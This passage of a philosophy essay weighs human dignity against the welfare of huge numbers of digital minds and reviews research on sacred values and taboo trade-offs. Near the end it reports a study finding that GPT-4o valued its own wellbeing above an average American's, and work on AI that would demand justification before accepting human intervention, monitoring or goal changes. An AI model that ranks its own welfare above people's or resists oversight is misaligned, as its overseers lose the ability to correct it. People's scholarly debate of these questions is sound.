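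Suppose the threshold for killing is a hundred billion good hours. If the victim loses 300,000, the trade makes the world better when *n* passes 300,000, but it remains wrong until *n* reaches a hundred billion. A threshold therefore differs from a greater weight on killing, because it creates a wide range in which the trade is both better and wrong. But a finite threshold, like a finite weight, only raises the *n* needed to permit the trade, and a large enough *n* will pass it. A company that wanted someone's land, and needed only to show that enough minds would gain from it, could keep copying digital minds until the constraint no longer applied.

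A defender of dignity must therefore accept the trade when *n* is large enough, make the constraint absolute, or deny that small gains to different minds add up to something that could override it.

#### Accepting the trade

A trillion good hours is about 114 million years of good life. Anyone who would kill one person to save a city already accepts that the stakes can be high enough to justify killing, and it may seem arbitrary to ignore an enormous good because it comes in small portions. The threshold could also be far above anything at stake in ordinary politics, so people would keep nearly all their present protection.

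Someone who takes this option can still say that the victim has a complaint. *Consequentializing Constraints* follows Judith Jarvis Thomson in distinguishing *infringing* a constraint, which is doing what it rules out, from *violating* it, which is doing so wrongly. A government that takes a person's house for a sufficiently good cause may infringe his right without violating it, and might owe him another house. It can offer little to a person it has killed. The threshold itself is also odd, because one additional good hour, for one mind among a hundred billion, makes it permissible to kill somebody.

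#### Making the constraint absolute

An absolute constraint has no threshold above which it gives way. An agent can also fully comply with it, unlike a lexical priority on preventing murder. If a person may be killed for a hundred billion good hours, then his worth is equivalent to some amount of welfare, even if nobody could have produced that amount before there were digital minds.

Germany's constitutional court took this kind of position when it ruled, in the name of human dignity, that the state may not shoot down a hijacked passenger plane to stop terrorists from using it as a weapon. Muders reports the philosopher Michael Rosen's objection, which is that the passengers will die within minutes anyway, while the people on the ground could live. An absolutist must say the same about killing one person to save a million, or a billion. Many who would gladly refuse the trade in the test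 case can't accept that. (She must also decide what to say about small risks of killing, which caused trouble for lexical views.)

#### Refusing to add up small gains

The remaining option starts from an example very close to the test case. Otsuka's *Are deontological constraints irrational?* describes a hypothetical fault that interrupts the broadcast of a World Cup match to a billion spectators. The authorities could conscript a worker to repair it, but he would certainly die. A utilitarian would have to send him if this produced the most happiness, but nearly everyone else thinks sending him would be monstrous. No single spectator has anything at stake that compares with the worker's life, and people don't seem to reach their verdict by estimating the spectators' enjoyment and finding it a little too small.

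Thomson turned this thought into a test for overriding a right, which Kamm describes in her interview. We compare what the right-holder would lose if we overrode the right with what *one* other person would lose if we respected it, and then repeat the comparison for each of the others. In the test case, every comparison is between a life and an hour. Doubling *n* doubles the number of comparisons but doesn't change any of them. This gives a defender of dignity the reason she wanted for leaving *n* out of the rule.

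The refusal can be narrow. Thomson's test concerns only when we may override a right, and it is consistent with a trillion good hours being better than a billion. It doesn't depend on the view of John Taurek, who went much further and denied that numbers should count even when a rescuer has to choose which people to save. Part of his case was that a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, and that if he may, a third party may also choose to save the man's arm. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that few people would accept this inference if it meant denying that the third party ought to save the life.

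Applied strictly, though, the test forbids killing one person to save a million, since none of the million would lose more than he would. A defender who finds this too severe can add up losses comparable to the victim's, while giving no weight against his life to anything as small as a headache or a good hour. This is a relevance view of the kind Hart defends, and, as discussed earlier, it is hard to say which losses are large enough to count. The table shows when each view permits killing one person, supposing that each of the million has forty years left to live.

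| View | To give a trillion minds one good hour each | To give one mind a thousand good years | To save a million people's lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of a hundred billion good hours | Permitted | Wrong | Permitted |
| Absolute constraint | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| One-to-one comparison | Wrong | Perhaps permitted | Wrong |
| Only comparable losses add up | Wrong | Perhaps permitted | Permitted |

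The middle column shows a problem for anyone who relies on refusing to add gains across individuals. Like Nozick's utility monster, a single super-beneficiary that would gain a thousand good years has far more at stake than a victim who has forty years left, and comparing the two requires no adding.

The defender can answer that the mind only misses out on a benefit, whereas the man would lose something he already has. This works for the test case, where the minds keep what they have if the agent does nothing. But suppose the mind will shut down unless someone kills the man, and would otherwise have lived for another thousand years. It now stands to lose much more than he does. To protect him, the defender would have to hold that no other individual's loss, however great, makes it permissible to kill him. That is an absolute constraint again, at least when only one other individual is in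 danger.

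## What the priority of dignity covers

Suppose nobody may ever kill or enslave a person for the sake of others, however much the others would gain. A farmer protected by this rule can still lose a great deal. A government might take his land for a data centre, depriving him of property he is entitled to. Or it might cut his pension instead, because a growing population of digital minds has an equal claim on the same budget. He would then get a smaller share of public money, but nobody would have taken anything that was his.

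Shulman and Bostrom make this point against philosophers who think that rejecting utilitarianism protects them from utility monsters. Even if nobody violates anyone's rights, digital minds could have stronger claims than humans to state aid and natural resources, which would reduce the share that humans could defensibly claim.

Many deontological theories forbid taking one person's possessions to benefit others, but few people would give property the same priority as life. If no amount of welfare could justify taking someone's money, a government could not tax the rich to feed the hungry. Property also depends on laws, which voters can change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if each AI instance had one vote, most political power would go to whichever digital minds copied themselves fastest. Those minds could then change property law without breaking any democratic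 rule.

### An equal stipend that nobody can live on

Shulman and Bostrom's main example is a universal basic income, which many people have proposed for a future in which AI takes most jobs. If digital minds have as strong a claim to it as humans do, the money could run out quickly.

Suppose a country of 10 million people has $240 billion a year to share out, and that a human needs at least $12,000 a year to live while a digital mind needs $100. This ratio of 120 to one is the same as in Shulman and Bostrom's earlier illustration about energy.

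| Digital minds | Equal stipend per year | How long it supports a human | How long it runs a digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $24,000 | Two years | – |
| 10 million | $12,000 | One year | 120 years |
| 1 billion | About $238 | About a week | More than two years |

With the daily copying described earlier, the stipend would fall below human subsistence on the twenty-fourth day, even though everyone would still receive the same amount. Spending each dollar where it buys the most life would be even worse for humans, because supporting a digital mind for a year costs about as much as supporting a human for three days.

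*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that equal treatment doesn't require equal cheques. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others don't receive, and few people call this unfair discrimination. By the same reasoning, a government could pay each human $12,000 and each digital mind $100. This is a good reply to the charge of discrimination, but the budget would then cover everyone only until there were 1.2 billion digital minds, which would take one more week of copying. After that, supporting one human would mean leaving 120 digital minds without support. (The minds might pay taxes, but Shulman and Bostrom expect that unrestricted copying could push their wages down to what it costs to run them.)

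The obvious remedy is to limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would surely respond with rules, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond for each child's upkeep. If such rules would be acceptable for such humans, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds. Limiting copying protects humans without assuming that they matter more, but it has to happen early, because it can't restore a budget that two billion existing minds have already exhausted.

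### Is a decent minimum part of dignity?

A defender of dignity may say that leaving someone destitute in a rich society also violates his dignity. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights seems to support such a connection, since it declares dignity inviolable just before listing people's rights. The philosopher Paul Weithman examines arguments from dignity to a right to escape extreme poverty.

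The simplest argument from dignity for relieving poverty is that people have dignity, a life of extreme poverty lacks it, and people shouldn't have to live without it. But if dignity is inherent, it is puzzling how poverty could remove it. Weithman therefore distinguishes a person's dignity from the dignity of her circumstances. A woman in a slum keeps her worth, but the slum is an unworthy setting for her, as a rubbish heap would be for a jewel. He thinks an argument based on this mismatch still fails, because it gives the government the wrong reason to act. A government that relieves poverty to correct a mismatch treats people as valuable objects, when it should act because poverty is bad for them.

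Weithman is more persuaded by an argument similar to one of Martha Nussbaum's. Living in a characteristically human way requires capacities such as the ability to reason, play and enjoy other people's company, which extreme poverty can prevent people from developing. But he doubts that this argument works on its own. People have dignity partly because they can plan and lead their own lives, and respecting that ability means consulting them about what they are entitled to. The argument therefore depends on some kind of social contract.

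If Weithman is right, digital minds that can plan and lead their own lives would also have a say. They might well object to a human minimum that leaves 120 of them with nothing.

If the minimum has lexical priority, a further problem is that keeping someone above it may cost an unlimited amount, whereas an agent can obey a rule against killing by doing nothing. Suppose a patient needs treatment to keep the basic capacities on Nussbaum's list, and each month of treatment costs twice as much as the last. If falling below the minimum counts as a grave violation, the government must keep paying as long as it has any money that other people's minimums don't require. The same difficulty arose for a government trying to prevent every murder.

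One solution is to define the minimum as a fixed amount of resources, such as $12,000 a year, whatever those resources achieve. A society can meet that demand if it limits the number of claimants, but the patient may still lose the capacities that the minimum was supposed to protect. Another solution is to give the minimum a large but finite weight, but then enough digital welfare would outweigh it. Either way, people would have less protection from destitution than from being killed.

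### Digital minds with dignity of their own

The test case gives dignity to the human and only welfare to the digital minds. This is hard to defend if those minds can reason, make plans and object to what others do to them. Shulman and Bostrom propose a *Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination*, under which two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. They propose a companion principle for beings that differ only in how they came to exist. An exact emulation of a person's brain, with the same experiences, would therefore have that person's moral status.

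The principle is weaker than its name suggests. As the Arb Research commentary notes, someone who thinks that only biological neurons can produce consciousness can accept the principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests. The principle also doesn't settle the status of minds very unlike ours. Bostrom and Shulman later added that equal status need not mean equal treatment. For example, a doctor might give a scarce drug to the younger of two patients because that patient would benefit more.

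Suppose an attacker is about to delete a thousand digital minds with the same status as humans. They have no backups, so deleting them amounts to killing them. An engineer can stop the attack only by killing an innocent human.

If only humans have dignity, the first number in the lexical pair is −1 if she kills him and 0 if she refuses, so refusing is better. If the minds have dignity too, the number is still −1 if she kills him, but −1,000 if she refuses. Killing him is then better, and the same strict priority means that no amount of human welfare can change that.

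Inviolability still protects him, because a status doesn't add up across individuals. But it protects digital minds from humans in the same way, and it doesn't require the engineer to favour the human when she can protect either side without violating anyone. The table gives the verdicts of three views on her options. In the second row, the attacker threatens both the human and the minds, and she can stop only one of the attacks.

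| What the engineer does | Lexical priority, only humans have dignity | Lexical priority, all have dignity | Inviolability for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills one human to save a thousand minds | Worse than refusing | Better than refusing | Wrong |
| Protects the thousand minds and not the human | Worse than protecting him | Better than protecting him | Right, if numbers count in rescues |
| Deletes one mind to save a thousand humans | Better than refusing | Better than refusing | Wrong |

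The result may also depend on how she counts. If the thousand minds are exact copies, they may be only one person. The first numbers then tie at −1, and welfare breaks the tie. But on Bostrom and Shulman's proposal that each run of a program adds its own experience, the copies probably have far more welfare at stake than the human, so the human still loses. Eric Schwitzgebel's essay *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes a mind that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again, and suggests that there may be no determinate answer to how many people it is. Without such an answer, she can't apply a ranking that starts by counting victims.

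Shulman and Bostrom suggest that economic pressure could lead companies to erase outdated minds very often and run newer ones on the same hardware. If each erasure were a grave violation of dignity, preventing erasures would take priority over human education and ordinary healthcare.

Doubting that digital minds have dignity doesn't help much either. In *The Full Rights Dilemma*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that if it is debatable whether AI systems are persons, we must risk either sacrificing real human interests for things that don't merit the sacrifice or gravely wronging persons. Lexical priority makes the first risk worse. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that all thousand minds have human dignity and a 99 per cent chance that none does. Refusing to kill the human then leads to ten violations on average, and killing him leads to one. If the engineer goes by the average, she should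 kill someone who is certainly a person to save minds that probably aren't. The same is true at any probability above one in a thousand. Shiller thinks that present AI systems are moral patients only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems meet those theories' requirements in some non-obvious way, but even that may not bring the probability down to one in a thousand.

### Could a being have more dignity than a person?

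Shulman and Bostrom's *super-patients* would have a higher moral status than humans. A super-patient's headache might matter more than a human's even if it hurt no more. Shelly Kagan's view allows for this, since he weights a being's interests by its status and bases status on psychological capacities. Others believe that humans have *full moral status*, which nothing can exceed.

If super-patients are possible, strict priority becomes dangerous for humans. The ranking might then have to compare three numbers in order, starting with violations of super-patients, then violations of humans, then welfare. Human dignity would matter only when options were tied on violations of super-patients, and it would be better to kill every human than to let one super-patient be killed.

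Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, discusses a similar worry that technologically enhanced humans with a higher moral status than persons might reduce ordinary people's immunity to permissible harm. Allen Buchanan had questioned both whether such beings are possible and whether their existence would harm anyone. Douglas argues that Buchanan's response fails, but offers a different response to the worry.

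A common reason for doubting that super-patients are possible is that full status may require only *enough* of some capacity. *Superhuman Moral Standing* points out that we don't give people extra status for being more rational than their neighbours, or for feeling more joy and sorrow. A far more intelligent mind might likewise have the same status as us.

But Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, note that if rationality and emotional depth place humans above other animals, it is unclear why beings with much more of both shouldn't rank above humans. They think this problem affects deontological views as well as utilitarian ones. It seems "suspiciously self-serving", they write, to put humans just above one threshold and deny that there is a higher one. There might also be capacities that humans can't imagine, as a sea turtle can't imagine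 cryptocurrency.

The suspicion is fair, but it doesn't show that a higher threshold exists. A defender can reply that someone who can demand a justification is owed one, even when a cleverer being would benefit from killing him. Inviolability fits this reply better than a lexical ranking does, provided a person's status depends on what he is like and not on how he compares with others.

### One ten-thousandth for humans

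Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise for dividing resources, in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent. They estimate that this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving everything to super-beneficiaries on a utilitarian view, and perhaps over 90 per cent as good as giving everything to humans from an ordinary human perspective, because digital minds would make the world so rich. In the table, each side's favourite policy scores 100, and the zeros are a simplification.

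| Policy | Utilitarian score | Human score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.01 per cent to humans, the rest to super-beneficiaries | 99.99 | 90 | About 95 |

Finite weights are enough to support the compromise without lexical priority. With these scores, it ranks highest when the human perspective has between about 0.011 and 91 per cent of the total weight. Strict priority for either perspective would rule it out, since each side slightly prefers having everything over the compromise. Shulman and Bostrom recommend the compromise as a hedge against moral error and a way to avoid conflict.

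The Arb Research commentary objects that they never explain the figure of 90 per cent. Presumably they think extra resources do little for people who already live very well, but Bostrom has suggested elsewhere that humans might discover new and expensive ways to live even better. The figure also depends on economic growth. If the economy became a million times larger, 0.01 per cent of it would be a hundred times today's economy, but if it became only a thousand times larger, humans would have to live on a tenth of what the world produces now.

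A share for humanity also doesn't guarantee anything to any individual human. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest that everybody should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. For eight billion people that comes to 0.0008 per cent, well within the 0.01 per cent. But even a guaranteed share for each person doesn't rule out killing someone for the sake of *n* digital minds, so we need a separate constraint against that.

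Jeff Sebo also looks for policies that benefit both humans and nonhumans. He thinks humans may give themselves some priority for now, partly because they need to invest in their own education and development, but might eventually have a duty to devote most of their resources to nonhumans. In their review of his book *The Moral Circle*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why, on Sebo's principles, we should assume that humans are allowed to meet their own needs at all. One possible answer is that humans have a right to a decent minimum.

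Any such arrangement has to last after digital minds become more numerous and powerful than humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. They acknowledge that engineering a mind's preferences this way may be objectionable, but reply that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences.

Recent work makes this look harder. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that creates Emma, an emulation of a human brain. To make her safe, the company confines her, monitors her and modifies her goals, which would be grave wrongs if done to a human. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) describes a related conflict, in which the conditions and values that let an AI flourish would often lead it to demand justification before accepting human intervention. Experts surveyed by Caviola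 and Saad disagreed about whether work on AI safety and work on digital welfare would help or hinder each other. Some expected aligned minds to need less coercive control, while others worried that monitoring and shutdowns could harm them.

Bradley and Saad don't think ethical alignment is impossible, but they conclude that developers should delay creating minds like Emma until they know how to make them safe without mistreating them.

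## Sacred values and taboo trade-offs

Arguments for the priority of dignity rely heavily on intuitions. Most people think it would be wrong to push the large man off the bridge, and many would refuse to kill one person so that a trillion digital minds could each have a good hour. These refusals may be evidence about how dignity and welfare compare, or they may only be a way to show other people what one values. Psychologists have studied such refusals since the 1990s, usually by asking people to accept money or another ordinary benefit in exchange for something they hold sacred.

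### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a *sacred value* as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", which rules out comparing it with ordinary, "secular" values or trading it for them. Philosophers distinguish higher rank from incomparability, but this definition combines them. It also concerns what a community professes, and Tetlock and colleagues note that people's actual choices may differ.

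They distinguish three kinds of trade-off. A *routine* trade-off sets one secular value against another, as when someone pays a cleaner. A *taboo* trade-off sets a sacred value against a secular one, such as a child's life against money. A *tragic* trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, as when a hospital has one liver and two dying children.

The test case looks like a taboo trade-off because it sets a life against enjoyable hours. If the digital minds were in agony, or about to be deleted, it would look more like a tragic trade-off.

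### Outrage and moral cleansing

For their first experiment, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 undergraduates from campus political groups between 1991 and 1994. The researchers could clearly classify 90 of them, as 34 liberals, 30 conservatives, 14 Marxist socialists and 12 libertarians. The students judged five routine purchases, such as food and a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones, including votes, transplant organs, adoption rights for orphans and a substitute to serve one's jail sentence. On seven-point scales, they rated how angry each deal made them, whether it should be banned, and whether someone who would permit it was cruel, irrational or crazy.

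Tetlock and colleagues combined these answers into a score for *moral outrage*. It averaged 4.48 for the taboo deals and 2.68 for the routine ones. Libertarians showed hardly any outrage at either, while socialists showed more than the others even at routine deals.

The experiment also tested for *moral cleansing*, the reaffirming of one's values after encountering a thought that seems to taint them. The students rated their willingness to volunteer to oppose a fictitious ballot proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before they read about the taboo deals and half afterwards. Liberals who answered before reading averaged 4.35, and those who answered afterwards averaged 5.68. The averages for conservatives were 4.48 and 5.46. The order made no difference among libertarians or socialists, though both groups were very small.

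The second experiment had 228 participants, who each read one version of a story about Robert, a hospital administrator. In the taboo version, Robert could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on things such as equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver and could save either Johnny or another boy. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others read that he found it very difficult and took a long time. The table shows participants' average outrage, again on a seven-point scale.

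| What Robert did | Johnny or the money | Johnny or another boy |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny | 2.45 | 3.72 |
| Chose the alternative | 5.41 | 3.81 |
| Decided quickly and easily | 3.23 | 4.37 |
| Decided slowly and with difficulty | 4.48 | 3.18 |

Participants judged Robert more favorably for thinking at length when he had to choose between two children's lives, but less favorably when he had to choose between a child's life and money. In the second case, known as the taboo story, long thought counted against him even if he made the choice most people consider right and saved the child, Johnny. Outrage averaged 1.51 when he saved Johnny at once and about 3.4 when he did so after much thought. Participants who read the taboo story were also more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign, especially if Robert had found the decision difficult (5.33, compared with 4.46 if he had found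 it easy).

Tetlock and colleagues connect these results with Raz's view that friendship requires people to refuse certain comparisons, which they sum up as "to compare is to destroy". But Robert's slowness and his difficulty always went together, so the experiment can't show which of them annoyed people. Someone who agonises over whether a boy is worth a million dollars has probably come close to choosing the money, and it is reasonable to think less of him for that. Tetlock and colleagues also accept that participants may have volunteered because they felt tainted, or simply because they had concluded that hospitals needed more organs.

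### Why some prices offend

Comparisons between very different things can be difficult without being offensive, as anyone choosing between apples and oranges knows. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, explain the offence by the kinds of relationship involved. They distinguish four, each of which allows a different sort of arithmetic:

- **Communal sharing** only separates members of a group from outsiders, as when all citizens enjoy police protection and nobody counts who uses more.
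- **Authority ranking** puts people or goods in order, as when veterans have priority for government jobs.
- **Equality matching** lets people add and subtract, as when they repay a favour or give each person one vote.
- **Market pricing** lets people calculate ratios, and so decide how much of one thing is worth a given amount of another.

On this account, a trade-off becomes taboo when someone uses one of these schemes to value something that belongs under another scheme. People object most strongly when somebody puts a price on what a family or community shares, and much less when somebody shares what he could have sold. Fiske and Tetlock think there is no higher scheme for settling conflicts between the four.

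Someone who says that a killing is as bad as losing *d* good hours is using market pricing, whatever the value of *d*. That would explain why raising *d* does little to make the formula less offensive. A lexical ranking resembles authority ranking, and Fiske and Tetlock point out that such an ordering permits lexical rules.

The theory also implies that taboos can change, because each culture decides which scheme applies to what. Fiske and Tetlock observe that Americans largely agree they owe compassion to fellow beings but argue bitterly about whether an owl or a two-month-old fetus is one. People could argue about digital minds in the same way. Those who came to see them as fellow members of a community might then see the test case as a tragedy rather than a sale.

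### Protected values and insensitivity to quantity

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, studied much the same phenomenon under another name. A *protected value* is one that people resist trading for others, particularly economic ones. Baron and Spranca suggested that such values express absolute rules about actions rather than judgments of how bad the consequences are. In five studies, people who resisted trade-offs also tended to get angry at them, deny that they were necessary, and be insensitive to quantity.

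Insensitivity to quantity means, for example, that someone with a protected value for forests tends to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. The quantity here is the size of the violation, whereas in the test case *n* is the size of the benefit. A person could therefore be insensitive to *n* and still think two killings worse than one, and a lexical ranking has both features. Someone who thinks one violation is as bad as many has a different view, closer to treating each violation as infinitely bad or to following a rule that forbids violations without ranking them.

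Other evidence points towards a rule about acts. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that people with protected values objected especially strongly to causing harm, as opposed to letting it happen. In one story, a dam threatens twenty species of fish. Opening it would save them but wipe out two other species downstream. People who held that no benefit could justify causing an extinction tolerated fewer downstream losses, and some would not open the dam if even one species would be lost. A lexical ranking that counted extinctions would favour opening it. Their refusal is more like refusing to violate one person to spare five.

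These findings have held up only in part. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, again found the link with harmful acts. Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, gave three of the same stories to 74 students. Half named the largest loss they would cause to prevent a greater one, as in the original study, and those with protected values again named lower figures. The other half answered yes or no to whether they would cause each of a series of losses, such as two species, then six, then ten. In this group, students with protected values instead accepted larger losses than the rest.

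Bartels and Medin suggest that the first format draws attention to whether to do any harm at all, while a list of numbers presupposes that some trade is acceptable. They borrow a comparison from Daniel Kahneman: someone may be reluctant to sell an heirloom at any price but, once she decides to sell, insist on the best price because she cares about it. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin (2004) found that people with strong protected values about the environment preferred to act, and gave the same answers whether outcomes were described as gains or losses.

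### How far the refusal bends

Baron and Leshner tested whether people mean it when they say that no benefit could justify a practice. In their first experiment, fifty students considered thirteen practices. Sixty-four per cent said that no benefit could justify doctors taking organs from dying patients without consent, the practice closest to the test case. When asked to think of a benefit that would, 59 per cent of these students did. Across all the practices, though, many who found a counterexample kept their original answer, and only about a tenth of the absolute refusals changed.

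In a later experiment with a comparison group, the share of absolute refusals fell from 48 to 34 per cent when participants had to look for benefits that would justify an action. The share stayed at about 47 per cent for actions they didn't have to reconsider.

Participants gave 51 answers about values they had at first called absolute. In 20, they would trade the value for more of the same thing, such as lives for lives or species for species, and in only nine did they name a different kind of benefit. Earlier questions had been about like-for-like trades, which may have prompted the like-for-like answers. Someone who would sacrifice one life to save many no longer treats life as inviolable, but she may still think that no amount of pleasure justifies a killing.

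Baron and Leshner also varied the risk. Participants imagined that they were officials deciding whether to approve a new kind of wheat, which might, for instance, kill one in a million of the people who ate it or drive a wild plant to extinction. Some said the wheat was acceptable only if it caused no harm. Yet these participants still approved it 43 per cent of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, and 7.5 per cent of the time when the chance of harm was one in ten. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held".

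The conclusion is a little hasty, because the researchers acknowledge that participants may have treated a tiny probability as zero. Lee-Stronach recommends that people who give one value strict priority do something similar. Accepting a tiny risk of a violation therefore doesn't show that someone would accept a violation that was sure to happen, even for a large enough gain.

Wording can also weaken a refusal. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody describes it as routine or tragic, and calls moral boundaries "alternately punitively rigid and forgivingly flexible". Robert, for example, would no longer seem to be choosing money over a boy if he said that the million dollars would buy equipment to save other children. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, applies the same idea to war, arguing that a taboo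 on a weapon can stop restraining individuals when it conflicts with another norm they accept. His example is General George Marshall's proposal to use chemical weapons.

This flexibility is surprising because taboo choices can feel simple. In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner (2008) gave 84 students in Zurich three decisions each and analysed 83 sets of answers. In one taboo trade-off, the president of a village council had to choose between flood protection and a facelift for the village square. The routine choice was between two jobs. Students rated each decision from 1 to 7.

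| Kind of trade-off | Difficulty | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2.89 | 2.90 |
| Taboo | 2.34 | 3.28 |
| Tragic | 5.25 | 4.75 |

The taboo choices were slightly more upsetting than the routine one but easier to make, and the tragic choices were by far the hardest. Hanselmann and Tanner report the same pattern over two experiments and suggest that a sacred value works as a shortcut. The difficulty of tragic choices is a more secure result than the ease of taboo ones. In the first experiment, the difference between taboo and routine choices came almost entirely from the flood choice, which scored 1.83 for difficulty. The other taboo choice, about safety at work, scored 2.85, practically the same as the routine choice of a job. People who have just lived through a flood are unlikely to put a village square first, so the flood choice may have been easy simply because one option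 was much better.

A value can also become less sacred without anyone proposing a trade. In *Instrumental Use Erodes Sacred Values*, Ruttan and Nordgren (2021) report six studies in which people regarded a sacred value as less sacred after seeing others use it for another purpose, as a company might use patriotism to sell trucks. In two of these studies they were also less willing to donate to related causes, and in a seventh study they resisted trade-offs less. Ruttan and Nordgren think such use changes people's sense of how others normally treat the value, and provokes too little outrage to trigger the protective reactions that Tetlock and colleagues observed. If they are right, years of advertisements about dignity may weaken the taboo more than an open offer to buy someone's dignity.

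### Exchange rates in language models

None of these experiments tested trade-offs against the welfare of digital minds. A few recent studies have examined how AI systems value people and other AIs. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated how language models trade off quantities of different goods, and found that the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied a higher value for its own wellbeing than for that of an average middle-class American. Its choices also ranked the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans.

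These figures can't show whether a model treats anything as sacred. The method fits a logarithmic curve to each good, and because a logarithm rises without limit, enough of one good will always match a given amount of another. The method would therefore produce an exchange rate even for a model that refused to trade a life for any number of good hours.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested five newer models in seven settings where they worked with other AIs. Their behaviour was often consistent with concern for those AIs' welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most such behaviour and was the most likely to support a subordinate agent that expressed distress. Such concern doesn't by itself imply a willingness to sacrifice a human for an AI.

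### Which structure does the behaviour fit?

People's reactions could reflect a lexical order, a refusal to compare, or a posture (a show of firmness that gives way under pressure). The table compares the main findings with each explanation.

| Finding | Lexical order | Refusal to compare | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger at someone who considers the trade for a long time | Explains it only if hesitation reveals bad priorities | Explains it | Explains it, if anger displays loyalty |
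| One violation seems as bad as many | Conflicts with it | Fits it | Fits it |
| Tragic choices are hard | Explains it only when the violations are equal | Fits it, if people can't be compared with each other | Fits it |
| People accept tiny risks of a violation | Conflicts with it, unless tiny risks count as zero | Conflicts with it, unless tiny risks count as zero | Explains it |
| New wording makes a trade acceptable | Fits it only if people change their minds about what is at stake | Fits it only if people change their minds about what is at stake | Explains it |

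The view that sacred values are a posture fits the evidence best, but partly because it is so flexible. People can hold a posture stubbornly, so the view would have fitted just as well if they had stood firm. It also fits some people better than others, and an average shift can hide many people who don't give way. In Baron and Leshner's second experiment, participants could choose from a long list of qualifications, and 38 per cent of their answers still said that they couldn't imagine any situation in which the action would be acceptable.

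Incomparability in the philosophers' sense fits these findings worst, even though Tetlock and colleagues borrowed Raz's idea of a refusal to compare. If people thought that neither Johnny nor the money was the better choice, they would have little reason to be so much angrier at Robert for choosing the money than for choosing Johnny.

Most participants may be better described as following a rule against certain acts without having decided when it stops applying. They apply it immediately to familiar cases, but when a psychologist asks about a cure for cancer or a one-in-ten-million risk, they have to work out an answer on the spot. Philosophers who believe in constraints are in a similar position, since they also disagree about thresholds and small risks.

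### The debunking argument

If the refusals are this unsteady, a critic can argue that they tell us little about dignity:

1. An intuition is weak evidence if people would have it whether or not it was true.
2. People refuse taboo trades partly to protect their self-image and their standing in a group, and they would have these motives whatever the truth about the value.
3. Their refusals also vary with the wording and format of the question, which have no bearing on how two values compare.
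4. So the refusals are weak evidence that dignity has absolute priority over welfare.

Baron, in *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, adds that protected values often come with false beliefs, and that reflection can reduce them. The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* points to a more ordinary motive for holding sacred values, since they save people the work of weighing things up and let them feel righteous about it.

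The argument has some force against anyone who treats a strong feeling as proof. Tetlock and colleagues found outrage over the sale of babies, and in a later experiment they found Christian fundamentalists rejecting, on religious grounds, speculation about how Jesus's life might have gone differently. People can evidently react this way in defense of many different beliefs, which can't all be true.

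The third premise is weaker than it looks. When Robert explains that the money would save other children, he is giving a new fact, not just changing the wording, and someone who holds life sacred should respond to it. Baron and Leshner also challenged people only to imagine benefits that would justify an action. They never asked those who had accepted a trade to imagine a version of it that would appal them. If they had, some of the acceptances might have turned out to be weakly held too.

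People sometimes keep objecting to a trade after their stated reasons have been answered. In *Tetlock and Taboo*, Bryan Caplan describes surveys by Tetlock in which about 90 per cent of respondents opposed markets in organs and adoption rights, mostly because the rich would be buying from the desperate. Tetlock then asked them to suppose that the poor had vouchers, that everyone had a generous guaranteed income, and that every other method had failed. About 60 per cent were still opposed. The surveys don't show whether this was blind aversion, as a critic will say, or whether the respondents had a reason that was never about consequences and struggled to put it into words, as a defender of dignity will say.

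### Taboos that guard something real

A taboo can also be worth having even if the value behind it is not infinite. Baron and Leshner cite the utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare's idea that people sometimes do best to follow a rule without exceptions, because they are so bad at recognising the exceptions. Most terrorists believe they are serving the greater good, but in hindsight almost none of them were, so it is better never to commit terrorism even when it seems justified. Similarly, a recovering alcoholic might refuse every drink, even though some might be harmless, because he has good reason not to trust his judgement about which ones are.

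Only 9 per cent of the answers from Baron and Leshner's participants gave this reason, that real exceptions exist but people can't recognise them. That doesn't count against the rule, since people can benefit from a habit without knowing why it works. Tetlock and colleagues likewise think that refusing outright to consider certain thoughts, which looks irrational in a scientist or an economist, can be a principled defence of a moral order.

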